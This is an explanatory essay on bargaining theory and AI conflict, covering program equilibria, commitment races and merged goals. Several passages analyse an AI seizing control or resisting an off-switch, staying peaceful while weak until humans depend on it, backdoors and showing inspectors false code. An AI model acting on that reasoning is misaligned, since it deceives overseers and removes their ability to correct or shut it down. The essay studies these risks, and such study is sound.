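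B would like to tell A when it would lose little by fighting, but a B that would lose a lot would say the same thing to get A to demand less. Fearon proves that in a game like this one, statements that don't directly change either side's payoffs affect neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random. Mobilising troops is more convincing because a less determined B would not dare to do it, but it is convincing partly because it makes war more likely.

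Fearon finds this pattern in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew Russia had reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

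Agents may also have secrets about their strength. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Japan could not usefully share what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

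Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an army that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its owner knows which. A strong army always beats a weak one, and equal armies have even odds, so the owner of a strong army expects to win three times out of four. If war costs each side 0.1, that owner expects 0.65 from fighting. When both armies are strong, both owners expect 0.65, so no division of the prize can satisfy them both.

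No method of negotiating can guarantee peace between these two rivals. If nobody ever fought, a weak side could claim to have a strong army without risk, so a strong side could not get better terms on average than a weak one. At least one side would then expect half the prize or less, and would rather fight whenever its army was strong. If they could see each other's armies, two strong rivals would know that war was worth only 0.4 to each and would split the prize equally.

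The argument that superintelligences would avoid war is stronger when rivals disagree because they reason badly. Two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds, so better thinking would help where human analysts disagree over shared evidence. Fearon suspected that poor reasoning explains more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when an opponent bargains hard, but he knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. Superintelligences might therefore avoid many of the wars that humans have fought.

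### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Cleverer agents might also invent a way of bargaining in which honesty is always the best strategy. For ordinary trade, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no such procedure can guarantee every trade that would benefit both sides. In one example, a seller owns an object that a buyer wants. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Trade can benefit both whenever the buyer's value is higher. If every such trade took place, the average combined gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a trade as 0.

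The theorem states that no procedure can achieve this if both parties are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises them. It covers haggling, auctions, mediation and anything a superintelligence might devise. The proof is this general because any bargaining game has the same results as a simpler one in which both parties report their values to a mediator, who then makes the moves they would have made, so it is enough to examine procedures in which each party does best by reporting honestly.

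The buyer is tempted to understate the object's value and the seller to overstate it. A mediator could remove both temptations by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value, so that neither could get a better price by lying. But if the object is worth 0.7 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.7, and the mediator must cover the 0.3 difference. If the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the mediator loses 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can secure every worthwhile trade with a smaller average loss.

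Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. One such procedure is a simple game in which both name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If *s* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they do not trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5.

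The loss is easy to calculate. The probability density of a difference *d* in the buyer's favour is 1 − *d*, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

Starting the integral from 0 gives the full available gain, 1/6, so the best procedure captures about 84 per cent of it. It loses only the least valuable trades, but these make up about 44 per cent of all trades that would have benefited both sides.

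The theorem doesn't apply directly to war. It requires doubt about whether trade is worthwhile, but when everyone knows the odds of winning, peace is certainly worthwhile. In the earlier example, a binding rule that divided the territory by those odds would always prevent war between A and B. The case of the two hidden armies fits the theorem better, because what the two sides expect to gain from fighting can add up to more than the whole prize.

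*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that such conflicts come from strategic incentives, not lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not fix them by default. More knowledge can even make them worse for one side. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives examples of games in which a defender does worse on average with the help of a well-informed AI than without it. The defender would be better off if the AI always kept quiet, but once the AI has learned the facts, it will sometimes have an incentive to reveal them, so its silence at other times also reveals information.

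### When promises do not bind

Agents with no secrets may still fight if they cannot make credible commitments. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others can see an agent will carry out even when that leaves it worse off. The inability to make such commitments was Fearon's second reason, and it matters most when the balance of power is changing.

Suppose both sides know that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war in this period, but that its chance will fall to 0.2 in the next period and stay there because B is growing stronger. Whoever wins a war keeps the territory for good, and the damage lasts, so attacking now is worth an average of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period to A. To prevent an attack, B can offer A the whole territory for this period, which is worth 1. But from the next period on, B would expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period from a war, so it would leave A at most 0.3.

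Let δ again be the discount factor. The current period then makes up 1 − δ of the total, and peace is worth at most

(1 − δ) + 0.3δ = 1 − 0.7δ

to A. A attacks when this is less than 0.5, which happens when δ is above about 0.71. If δ is 0.5, peace is worth up to 0.65 and A accepts it. If δ is 0.9, peace is worth at most 0.37 and A goes to war. In Fearon's own version, the two sides pay for the war only once and the rising side later takes as much as it can get. With the same odds, A then attacks whenever δ is above about 0.53.

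Both sides would do better than this if A kept 0.6 of the territory forever, since A would get 0.6 instead of 0.5 and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But B would have no reason to respect such an agreement once it had grown stronger, and A can foresee that. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept in a later peace, even if it expects no later attack.

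Patience helped to keep the farmers honest, but here it makes war more likely, and an AI that does not age may be very patient. If A is patient, it cares so much about its long decline that no concession today can make up for it, so it goes to war.

The size and speed of the change matter too. If A's odds fell only to 0.4, B could still leave it 0.5 in later periods, as much as A expects from fighting now, and A would have no reason to attack however patient it was. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different kinds of war. AI might cause such a shift between countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and a rival that does not know whether the state would use that advantage to violate its sovereignty. The rival may attack first unless the state can demonstrate its restraint.

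A rapid shift can also come from the attack itself. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead gunslinger cannot retaliate, so repeating the game does not help keep the peace.

An advantage to striking first can also eliminate the range of bargains that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the disputed prize by fighting. A will then keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.65, and B will do so only if A's share is at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars between states, though he thinks they make other causes more dangerous. Software that could disable a rival in seconds might give much larger first-strike advantages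 than armies have had.

Defenders of the view that rational agents never fight can reply that the agents could agree on a test, such as a simulated war or a real one over 1 per cent of the disputed resources, and promise to accept the result. This would avoid most of the damage. But an accurate simulation requires facts that each side wants to hide, and the loser has to keep its promise. The test therefore helps only agents that have already largely solved both of Fearon's problems.

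### Which causes would intelligence remove?

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends Fearon's list to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with at least broadly human abilities. Clifton adds cases in which agents fail to coordinate and cases in which at least one of them does not count fighting itself as a loss. The table also includes misjudged odds, which Clifton leaves out because the list is about rational agents.

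| Cause of conflict | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Misjudged odds | Better reasoning |
| Private information | A way to prove the facts, and a reason to do so |
| Promises that do not bind | A way to make binding promises |
| Incompatible commitments | Coordination before either side commits itself |
| Spite, or refusal to compromise | Different goals |

Intelligence removes the first cause directly. It could help with the next two by making new technology possible. Clifton suggests that AGIs might let rivals inspect copies of themselves, or build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. If agents can reveal information on the enforceable condition that others do not misuse it, a peaceful equilibrium always exists.

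Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might still not manage this. They might be able to start a destructive war well before they can build trustworthy successors. An agent that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall behind a rival that did not. It may also be impossible to summarise what a very complex civilisation would fight for, in which case others could only find out by running simulations that need a lot of computing power. Partial progress could make matters worse, because agents that get better at making binding commitments but not at sharing information may make more threats and have to carry out more of them.

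Agents that can prove anything and bind themselves to anything can still fight if they make incompatible commitments. For example, A might commit to accepting no less than 0.65 while B commits to conceding no more than 0.55, like the two agents that would each accept no less than $80 out of $100. Either commitment alone would have led to peace, since both figures lie inside the original bargaining range. But if each agent commits before learning what the other has done, they fight, and the better they are at keeping their word, the less likely they are to back out. The danger grows if each hurries to commit first. Clifton thinks agents could reduce it by also committing to another round of bargaining if their first commitments clash.

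The last cause in the table is spite, which means valuing a rival's losses for their own sake. If A cares as much about reducing B's share as about increasing its own, it will now reject any share below 0.6, which halves the bargaining range. If B feels the same way about A, there is no settlement that both prefer to war. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely but notes that weaker forms could arise in training, for example if developers select systems for outperforming their opponents rather than for doing well in absolute terms. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence would not rule out such goals.

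### War between AI and humanity

Most of this theory concerns states, which have more in common with one another than AI systems have with humans. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly as much power as humanity. Goldstein argues that the standard causes of war would be unusually strong between such systems and humans.

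Each side would find it hard to judge who would win. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into the probability of winning a war, and there would be no earlier wars between AI and humans to learn from. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently. Goldstein expects many people to be overconfident because they will assume that AI systems can never be more than obedient tools. Both sides would have reason to bluff, and bluffs would be harder to detect because so little is known about AI capabilities.

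The balance of power would probably also be changing. AI systems have improved predictably as developers have used more data and computing power, and they have sometimes gained new abilities suddenly. They might eventually improve themselves. Humans would then, like A, have a reason to attack before it was too late, and the AI systems might strike first because they expected this.

Some of the most important things humans and an AI system could bargain over would change the balance of power between them. If humans allow the system to improve itself a little, it becomes somewhat more powerful and can demand more. A system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and has to trust humans not to use it.

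Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies keep wars limited by recognising the same obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So a side should show restraint only if it thinks its enemy is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human armies can build that expectation partly because each side has cities and civilians that the other could attack. AI systems might have neither, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

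In a related model from *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), humans choose between trusting an AI and trying to shut it down, while the AI chooses between staying peaceful and trying to seize control. With some payoffs, mutual trust and mutual attack are both equilibria, so the outcome depends largely on what each side expects the other to do. If the AI's incentive to seize control is strong enough, conflict is the only equilibrium.

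Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and creating more similarities between humans and AIs. For example, humans could keep military and civilian AI systems clearly separate, or give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Legal rights to own property and trade might also give AI systems more to lose from war. These measures could conflict. Better measurement would reduce disagreement about each side's odds of winning, but it would also show humans more clearly that they were losing ground. A side that can foresee its own decline has a reason to attack.

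Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems of roughly human power. He thinks strategic models stop applying once the gap in power is large enough, just as they do not apply when people step on anthills. Even if the bargaining model still applied, the weaker side would get little from a settlement. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce its expected payoff by the equivalent of 1% of what was in dispute, it would accept no less than 98%. A peaceful settlement would still be possible, but humanity could get at most 2%.

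### The cost of outwitting a rival

Peace also uses up resources if each side has to keep guarding against the other. Suppose A and B divide their territory 0.6 to 0.4, but each must spend 0.15 in every period on deterring an attack. That leaves A with 0.45 and B with 0.25. Both would rather fight, because they expect 0.5 and 0.3 from a war that leaves the winner with nobody to guard against. Both would do better still if they disarmed, but neither can trust the other to do it. Powell identifies this as a further cause of war, separate from shifts in power.

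Superintelligences might devote a lot of resources to defence of this sort. In the talk *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) expected that a lone intelligent machine would organise itself compactly to save energy, while machines in conflict would make their physical structure and behaviour as complicated as possible, so that rivals had to waste resources on observing and modelling them. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction". He thought it would give all the machines a reason to agree on peaceful coexistence, because it would use up resources on every side. They would have that reason, but agreeing to stop being complicated would require the same trust as agreeing to disarm.

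Omohundro also gave a reason why weaker agents might survive alongside stronger ones. Posing a problem is often much easier than solving it. This follows from P ≠ NP, the standard assumption in computer science that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. A weak agent could protect itself with puzzles that would take too many resources for even a far more intelligent rival to solve.

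It is unclear how much protection this would give. P ≠ NP means only that some cases are hard, whereas the weak agent would need an easy way to generate puzzles that are reliably hard. Puzzles also protect secrets better than they protect land or energy, which a stronger rival could take by force without solving the puzzle.

### Positions that nobody can win

Intelligence is also only one of the factors that decide a contest. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines a chess game against a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. Even a mediocre player with a full set of pieces should win. Hoel thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for the best human players to win consistently at StarCraft, a computer strategy game. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone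 agent must defeat every nation on Earth without dying. He argues that no strategy can win it reliably, because humanity has overwhelming numbers and resources and is too chaotic to predict.

Even great intelligence probably can't overcome every disadvantage. In Fearon's terms, a side's odds of winning depend on its resources as well as its skill, so a superintelligence with few resources might be very unlikely to win. It would then have strategic reasons to bargain, whether or not it had a conscience.

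The argument is weaker when applied to the world, because the rules of chess list every legal move, while nobody has a complete list of the moves available in a contest with humanity. Even a losing chess player might persuade the opponent to resign or offer them something they want more than victory, and finding moves that others have missed is one of the main uses of intelligence. A superintelligence could also beat an opponent too chaotic to predict, either with a plan that works whatever the opponent does or by using small interventions to steer the opponent's behavior.

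A superintelligence might not have to start out alone against the whole world either. One of Hoel's readers suggested that people would willingly let AI systems make more and more of their decisions until they could no longer manage without them. A superintelligence that expected this would have good reason to stay peaceful while it was weak. Humans would then face the same problem that A faced with B, because they could trust a promise of continued peace only as far as something made it binding.

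## What inspection, binding promises and merged goals would change

Computer programs might be able to make binding promises by letting other programs read their code, which humans can't do with their minds. In Fearon's account, rational states go to war because they can't check certain facts or trust each other's promises. Agents that could inspect one another's code might have neither problem. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that superintelligences would escape strategic traps that people and states fall into.

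### Programs that read each other

Take the two farmers again, who get 3 each if both are honest and 1 each if both steal. This time they play only once, so there are no later nights on which to retaliate. Each farmer submits a program that will act on the farmer's behalf, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposed one that amounts to a single line:

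*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both farmers submit this program, the texts match and each farmer gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program steals, so A gets at most 1. Neither farmer can gain by being the only one to switch programs, and Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium. Stealing would still be better for A if B's behaviour were fixed, but any change to A's program also changes what B's program does.

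Because the punishment here comes at the same moment as the theft, honesty requires no patience, whereas in the repeated game it required a discount factor of at least 0.5.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to any game with any number of players. Everyone submits a program that specifies what each player should do and how the others will punish a player who submits a different one. Players have no reason to depart from this plan if it gives them at least as much as they would get when punished.

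This is a folk theorem for games played only once, and like the original, it allows unfair arrangements. For example, the farmers' programs could have A steal with 50% probability while B never steals. B can't do better by submitting another program, because A's program would then steal for certain.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) generalised this from programs to anything that can bind its owner in advance, such as a published price or a hired agent. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer or do without one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, and flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle amicably, and neither can gain by switching.

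Conditional promises that refer to each other can be impossible to keep together. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by having each player's commitment device respond to the other player's choice of device, not to what that device ends up doing. They prove that, for any two-player game, a suitable set of voluntary devices can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the other tried to minimize its payoff.

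Some of these combinations need a shared lottery. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. If the players randomise separately and their average payoffs are equal, each can average at most about 3.1. If they toss a shared coin to decide which of them gives way, each averages 5.

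### Cooperation by proof

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that two such programs will both defect if one contains an extra, irrelevant comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

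*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots also cooperate when they meet, but this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

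The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, if a formal system that can do basic arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then each program can find a proof that the other will cooperate.
2. Each program therefore cooperates, so P is true.
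3. This reasoning uses only the programs' code, so the proof system can carry it out too. It can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Step 4 seems to conclude more than the earlier steps justify. The proof of Löb's theorem constructs a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove both S and that S is provable, so it can prove P. By step 3, P is then true. The system has now shown that if S is provable, P is true. This is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and P follows.

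No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation. The argument for cooperation doesn't depend on how the code is written. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different proof systems.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it could exploit them. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it would steal from a farmer whose code showed that he would always be honest. Readable code therefore helps agents that retaliate, but it can let others exploit agents that don't.

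These programs are idealised, since they can search for proofs of any length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that stop searching at some maximum length. Two such programs still cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if the maximum is large enough. This holds even if different people wrote them.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, designed a program that can cooperate without relying on proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright, and each earlier program copies that cooperation. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain contains 20 programs on average. Against this program, one that always steals gets 5 one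 time in 20 and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes simulation as more practical than proof.

### Sharing secrets on conditions

Proofs about code do not help if players hide facts about the world. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries, A and B, disputing some territory. A does not know whether B's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the weak point in B's defences.

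Suppose A would gain the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory from a surprise attack on B's weak point, and lose 0.2 from an attack on the other place. If A had to guess which place was weak, it would lose 0.05 on average, so it would not attack. After an inspection, A would know where to attack and would gain 0.1 for certain. A strong B may therefore refuse inspectors, even though they would show A that it ought to make a better offer. If it does, the two countries go to war.

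DiGiovanni and Clifton give the players devices that control both what they reveal and what they do. B's device could disclose everything to A's, but only if A's device is bound to make a fair offer and not to attack the weak point. They prove that such devices can sustain every efficient result, meaning any result where no player could do better without making another worse off.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can do this for ordinary trade, but in their model the buyer and seller can lie about what the object is worth to them. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that nobody can disclose a false fact. With such devices, the seller who valued an object at 0.4 and the buyer who valued it at 0.6 could reveal both values and trade at 0.5.

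An agent's code may contain its secrets, so a rival that reads the code to check a promise might also learn the agent's weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a sealed box. The copies could read each other completely but report only the disclosures and actions that their devices had settled on. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

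### One agent with two goals

Two agents could also stop being rivals by replacing themselves with a single agent that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. People call this merging of goals, or a value handshake.

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips and an AI that wants only staples dispute 100 tonnes of steel. The paperclip-maker has 99 per cent of the bargaining power, meaning it would win a war 99 times out of 100. A war would destroy 10 tonnes. The table shows how much steel would go to each product.

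| | Paperclips (tonnes) | Staples (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| Merger weighted by the odds of winning | 99 | 1 |
| Merger that splits the savings equally | 94.1 | 5.9 |
| Merger on the staple-maker's best terms | 89.1 | 10.9 |

If they merge on a 99-to-1 basis, the paperclip-maker gets 9.9 tonnes more than it could expect from war and the staple-maker gets 0.1 tonnes more, a gain of 11 per cent for each. They could gain more if their needs differed, for example if some of the steel was in pieces too short for paperclips. Their successor needs no guards against itself, and it has no reason to go back on the deal later because its goal is to make both products.

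They would have to be careful how they combined the goals. Suppose the successor multiplied the number of paperclips by 0.99 and the number of staples by 0.01, then maximised the total. If both products use the same amount of steel, it would make no staples at all, since any piece of steel would score 99 times as much as a paperclip. The staple-maker would have done better to fight. They could instead tell the successor to maximise

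(paperclips)^0.99 × (staples)^0.01,

which does lead it to divide the steel 99 to 1.

They also still have to bargain over the weights. Both would prefer a merger to a war if it reserved between 0.9 and 10.9 tonnes for staples, so the paperclip-maker might insist on 1 tonne and the staple-maker on 5.9. They need to settle this before they merge, while they are still rivals. In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80 per cent, the negotiation fails, and one of them sets off a doomsday device.

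### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

Allan Dafoe, who helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, discussed the strongest form of this optimism, which he calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The hypothesis is that as AI systems become more capable, they will become good enough at cooperating to solve global coordination problems. If this is true, people need only make AGI safe and aligned with human goals, and it can deal with arms races and other collective failures for them.

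Dafoe finds one scenario especially compelling and credits it to the researcher Carl Shulman. Two AIs build a third together, each checks that the new AI is not secretly biased towards the other, and they hand over power to it. This is like merging goals, but Dafoe says only that it might be possible and that nobody should count on it.

Dafoe also gives reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Humans share a biology and much of their culture, so they can often guess what other people want, and negotiators can read the newspapers of a rival democracy. But AI systems might want very strange things, and might be happy to gamble everything on an even chance of doubling what they have. An AI would also have no obvious reason to let its opponent read its artificial neurons during a negotiation.

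Even complete access to a system might not be enough for an inspector. Dafoe worries about backdoors, hidden triggers that make a system behave completely differently. A backdoor as small as a single neuron might reverse the meaning of everything the inspector had read.

The theorems on program equilibrium assume that the code a player shows is the code that acts. In reality, farmer A could show B a copy of FairBot and then send out a program that steals. Farmer A could also run FairBot while a second program, unknown to B, robbed the barn. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this among the main practical obstacles to their scheme. They add that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its many adjustable numbers, so systems from different developers may not understand each other unless the developers plan for it.

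An undetected trick would be especially damaging in a merger. A country that discovers a treaty violation can still retaliate, but the staple-maker would no longer exist by the time its successor turned out to care only about paperclips.

### Disagreement about what is fair

If inspection works perfectly, agents can sustain almost any bargain, but they still have to choose one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows why even well-meaning agents who want the fairest bargain might fail to agree on which one that is. In one of its games, two players get nothing unless they both choose Bach or both choose Stravinsky.

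| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky gives the larger minimum, 2 instead of 1. A third standard, from John Nash, multiplies the two players' gains. By that standard, tossing a coin is best, because the average gains are 3 and 1.5 and their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either Bach or Stravinsky. All three standards are impartial, but if A follows the first and B the second, A chooses Bach, B chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing.

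Stastny and colleagues found the same problem in AI agents that learned by trial and error. They trained the agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the newly matched agents usually cooperated. In games like Bach or Stravinsky, the new pairs did slightly worse than the original pairs when both agents followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse when they followed different ones.

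They then built agents that could switch standards when they noticed their opponent following a different one. Coordination now failed only when the agents had no acceptable standard in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit. If A accepts either standard and B insists on equality, they choose Stravinsky, and A gets 2 instead of 4. Each player would therefore prefer the other to be flexible.

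### Commitment races

An agent that wants its opponent to be flexible can try to commit first. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A drives on** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If A throws the steering wheel out of the window and B sees it, B's best response is to swerve, which gives B 1 instead of −9 and gives A 5. So each driver wants to throw out the wheel first, and if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

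They might take that risk without making any mistake. Suppose that A thinks B will throw out the wheel at that same moment with probability *q*. If A throws out the wheel too, A's average payoff is

5(1 − *q*) − 9*q* = 5 − 14*q*.

If A keeps the wheel, A gets 1 if B has committed and 3 if B hasn't and both swerve. A's average is then 3 − 2*q*, so committing is better if *q* is below 1/6. If each driver commits with probability 1/6, neither can do better by changing that probability, and they crash in one game out of 36 on average.

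Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that powerful AI systems might behave like these drivers. The outcome of such a race depends on who learns about the other's commitment before making their own. An agent that is very good at predicting its rival could be at a disadvantage, because it may foresee the rival's commitment and give in. It then has a reason to commit early, before it has learned or thought much.

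Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly because they use different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each makes a demand that seems reasonable to itself and outrageous to the other, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo answers the objection that a superintelligence would foresee this by arguing that the pressure to commit comes early, perhaps before the system is wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that people rarely ruin themselves by making rash threats. But people can't make themselves carry out a threat by editing a line of code, and an AI might also have less reason to fear retaliation. Kokotajlo holds these views tentatively and does not claim that disaster is the default outcome.

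The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if an agent promised to back down when demands clash, a rival who knew this would demand more. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence could avoid being exploited by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. The post's author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposal might stop slightly incompatible demands from ending in disaster.

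### Making conflict cheaper without settling it

The drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. But if A expects B to swerve anyway, A expects to get 5 by driving straight and will refuse the toss. A may also refuse while privately expecting to swerve, because accepting would reveal that expectation.

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the original game would have gone, so the players don't need to agree on who would have won.

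Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through an example with the same payoffs. Instead of driving, each player writes "swerve" or "drive on" on a piece of paper, and both are bound to accept these results:

| | B writes "swerve" | B writes "drive on" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "swerve"** | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **A writes "drive on"** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

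Each number is half the original payoff plus 2.5. No payoff is lower than before, and most are higher. But the strategic choice has not changed. Committing blindly to "drive on" is still better only if the other player is less than 1/6 likely to do the same. If the players commit with that probability, as they would have driven on in the cars, their average payoff rises from about 2.7 to about 3.8.

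The improvement comes from another option B has in this version of the game, which is to concede completely. This is worth 8 to A and nothing to B. B would never do so in the original game, but once the players can make binding payments, B can concede and A can pay B a share of the 8. If both write "drive on", a lottery decides whether the cars really crash, with a 5 in 12 chance that they do.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes similar methods for AI systems. An AI could adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless goal it cares about only so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of what the AI really values. Or agents could keep their original demands but promise to choose a less destructive form of conflict if those demands clash. For example, the two agents negotiating over a successor might both still try to take over, but without the doomsday device.

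These methods reduce the damage from conflict but don't settle who gets what. Agents that expect conflict to be less damaging might demand more, and rivals who foresaw this could refuse to take part. Several improvements may be possible, each better for a different agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs would probably use such methods anyway, but worries that an early, careless commitment could rule them out.

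### Before the bargaining starts

Most of these results identify equilibria, which are pairs of programs that neither side would want to depart from. They don't explain how two AIs that have never met would choose a matching pair. For example, one might submit a program that offers to split a resource equally, while the other submits one that demands 70 per cent.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni put more weight on how agents get to that point. In this model, two agents first prepare, then start to bargain once each knows exactly which program the other has committed to. While preparing, they can bind themselves in stages, learn about each other, or develop better ways to make commitments. An agent might block its own sources of information so that its rival gains nothing by committing early. If the agents' demands are incompatible, each does whatever its program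 prescribes for that case, which might mean leaving the resource alone or fighting.

DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or predict each other's commitments accurately, so even very capable agents could prepare badly and end up in conflict. The model does optimistically assume that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It also leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. The framework has few results so far, and DiGiovanni plans to work out its implications in later posts.

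### Agents outside the agreement

This theory gives good reason to expect that agents able to meet its conditions would cooperate more than humans do. But they would still have strategic incentives. FairBot cooperates because its opponent will, and Tennenholtz's plans are stable because every program contains a punishment. Agents would compete at an earlier stage, over who commits first, what they reveal and how much weight each goal gets in a merger.

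The theorems also guarantee some players very little. In Tennenholtz's version, each player in equilibrium gets at least what it could secure if all the others combined against it. That may be a lot for a strong player, but it may be nothing for one that the others could destroy without loss to themselves.

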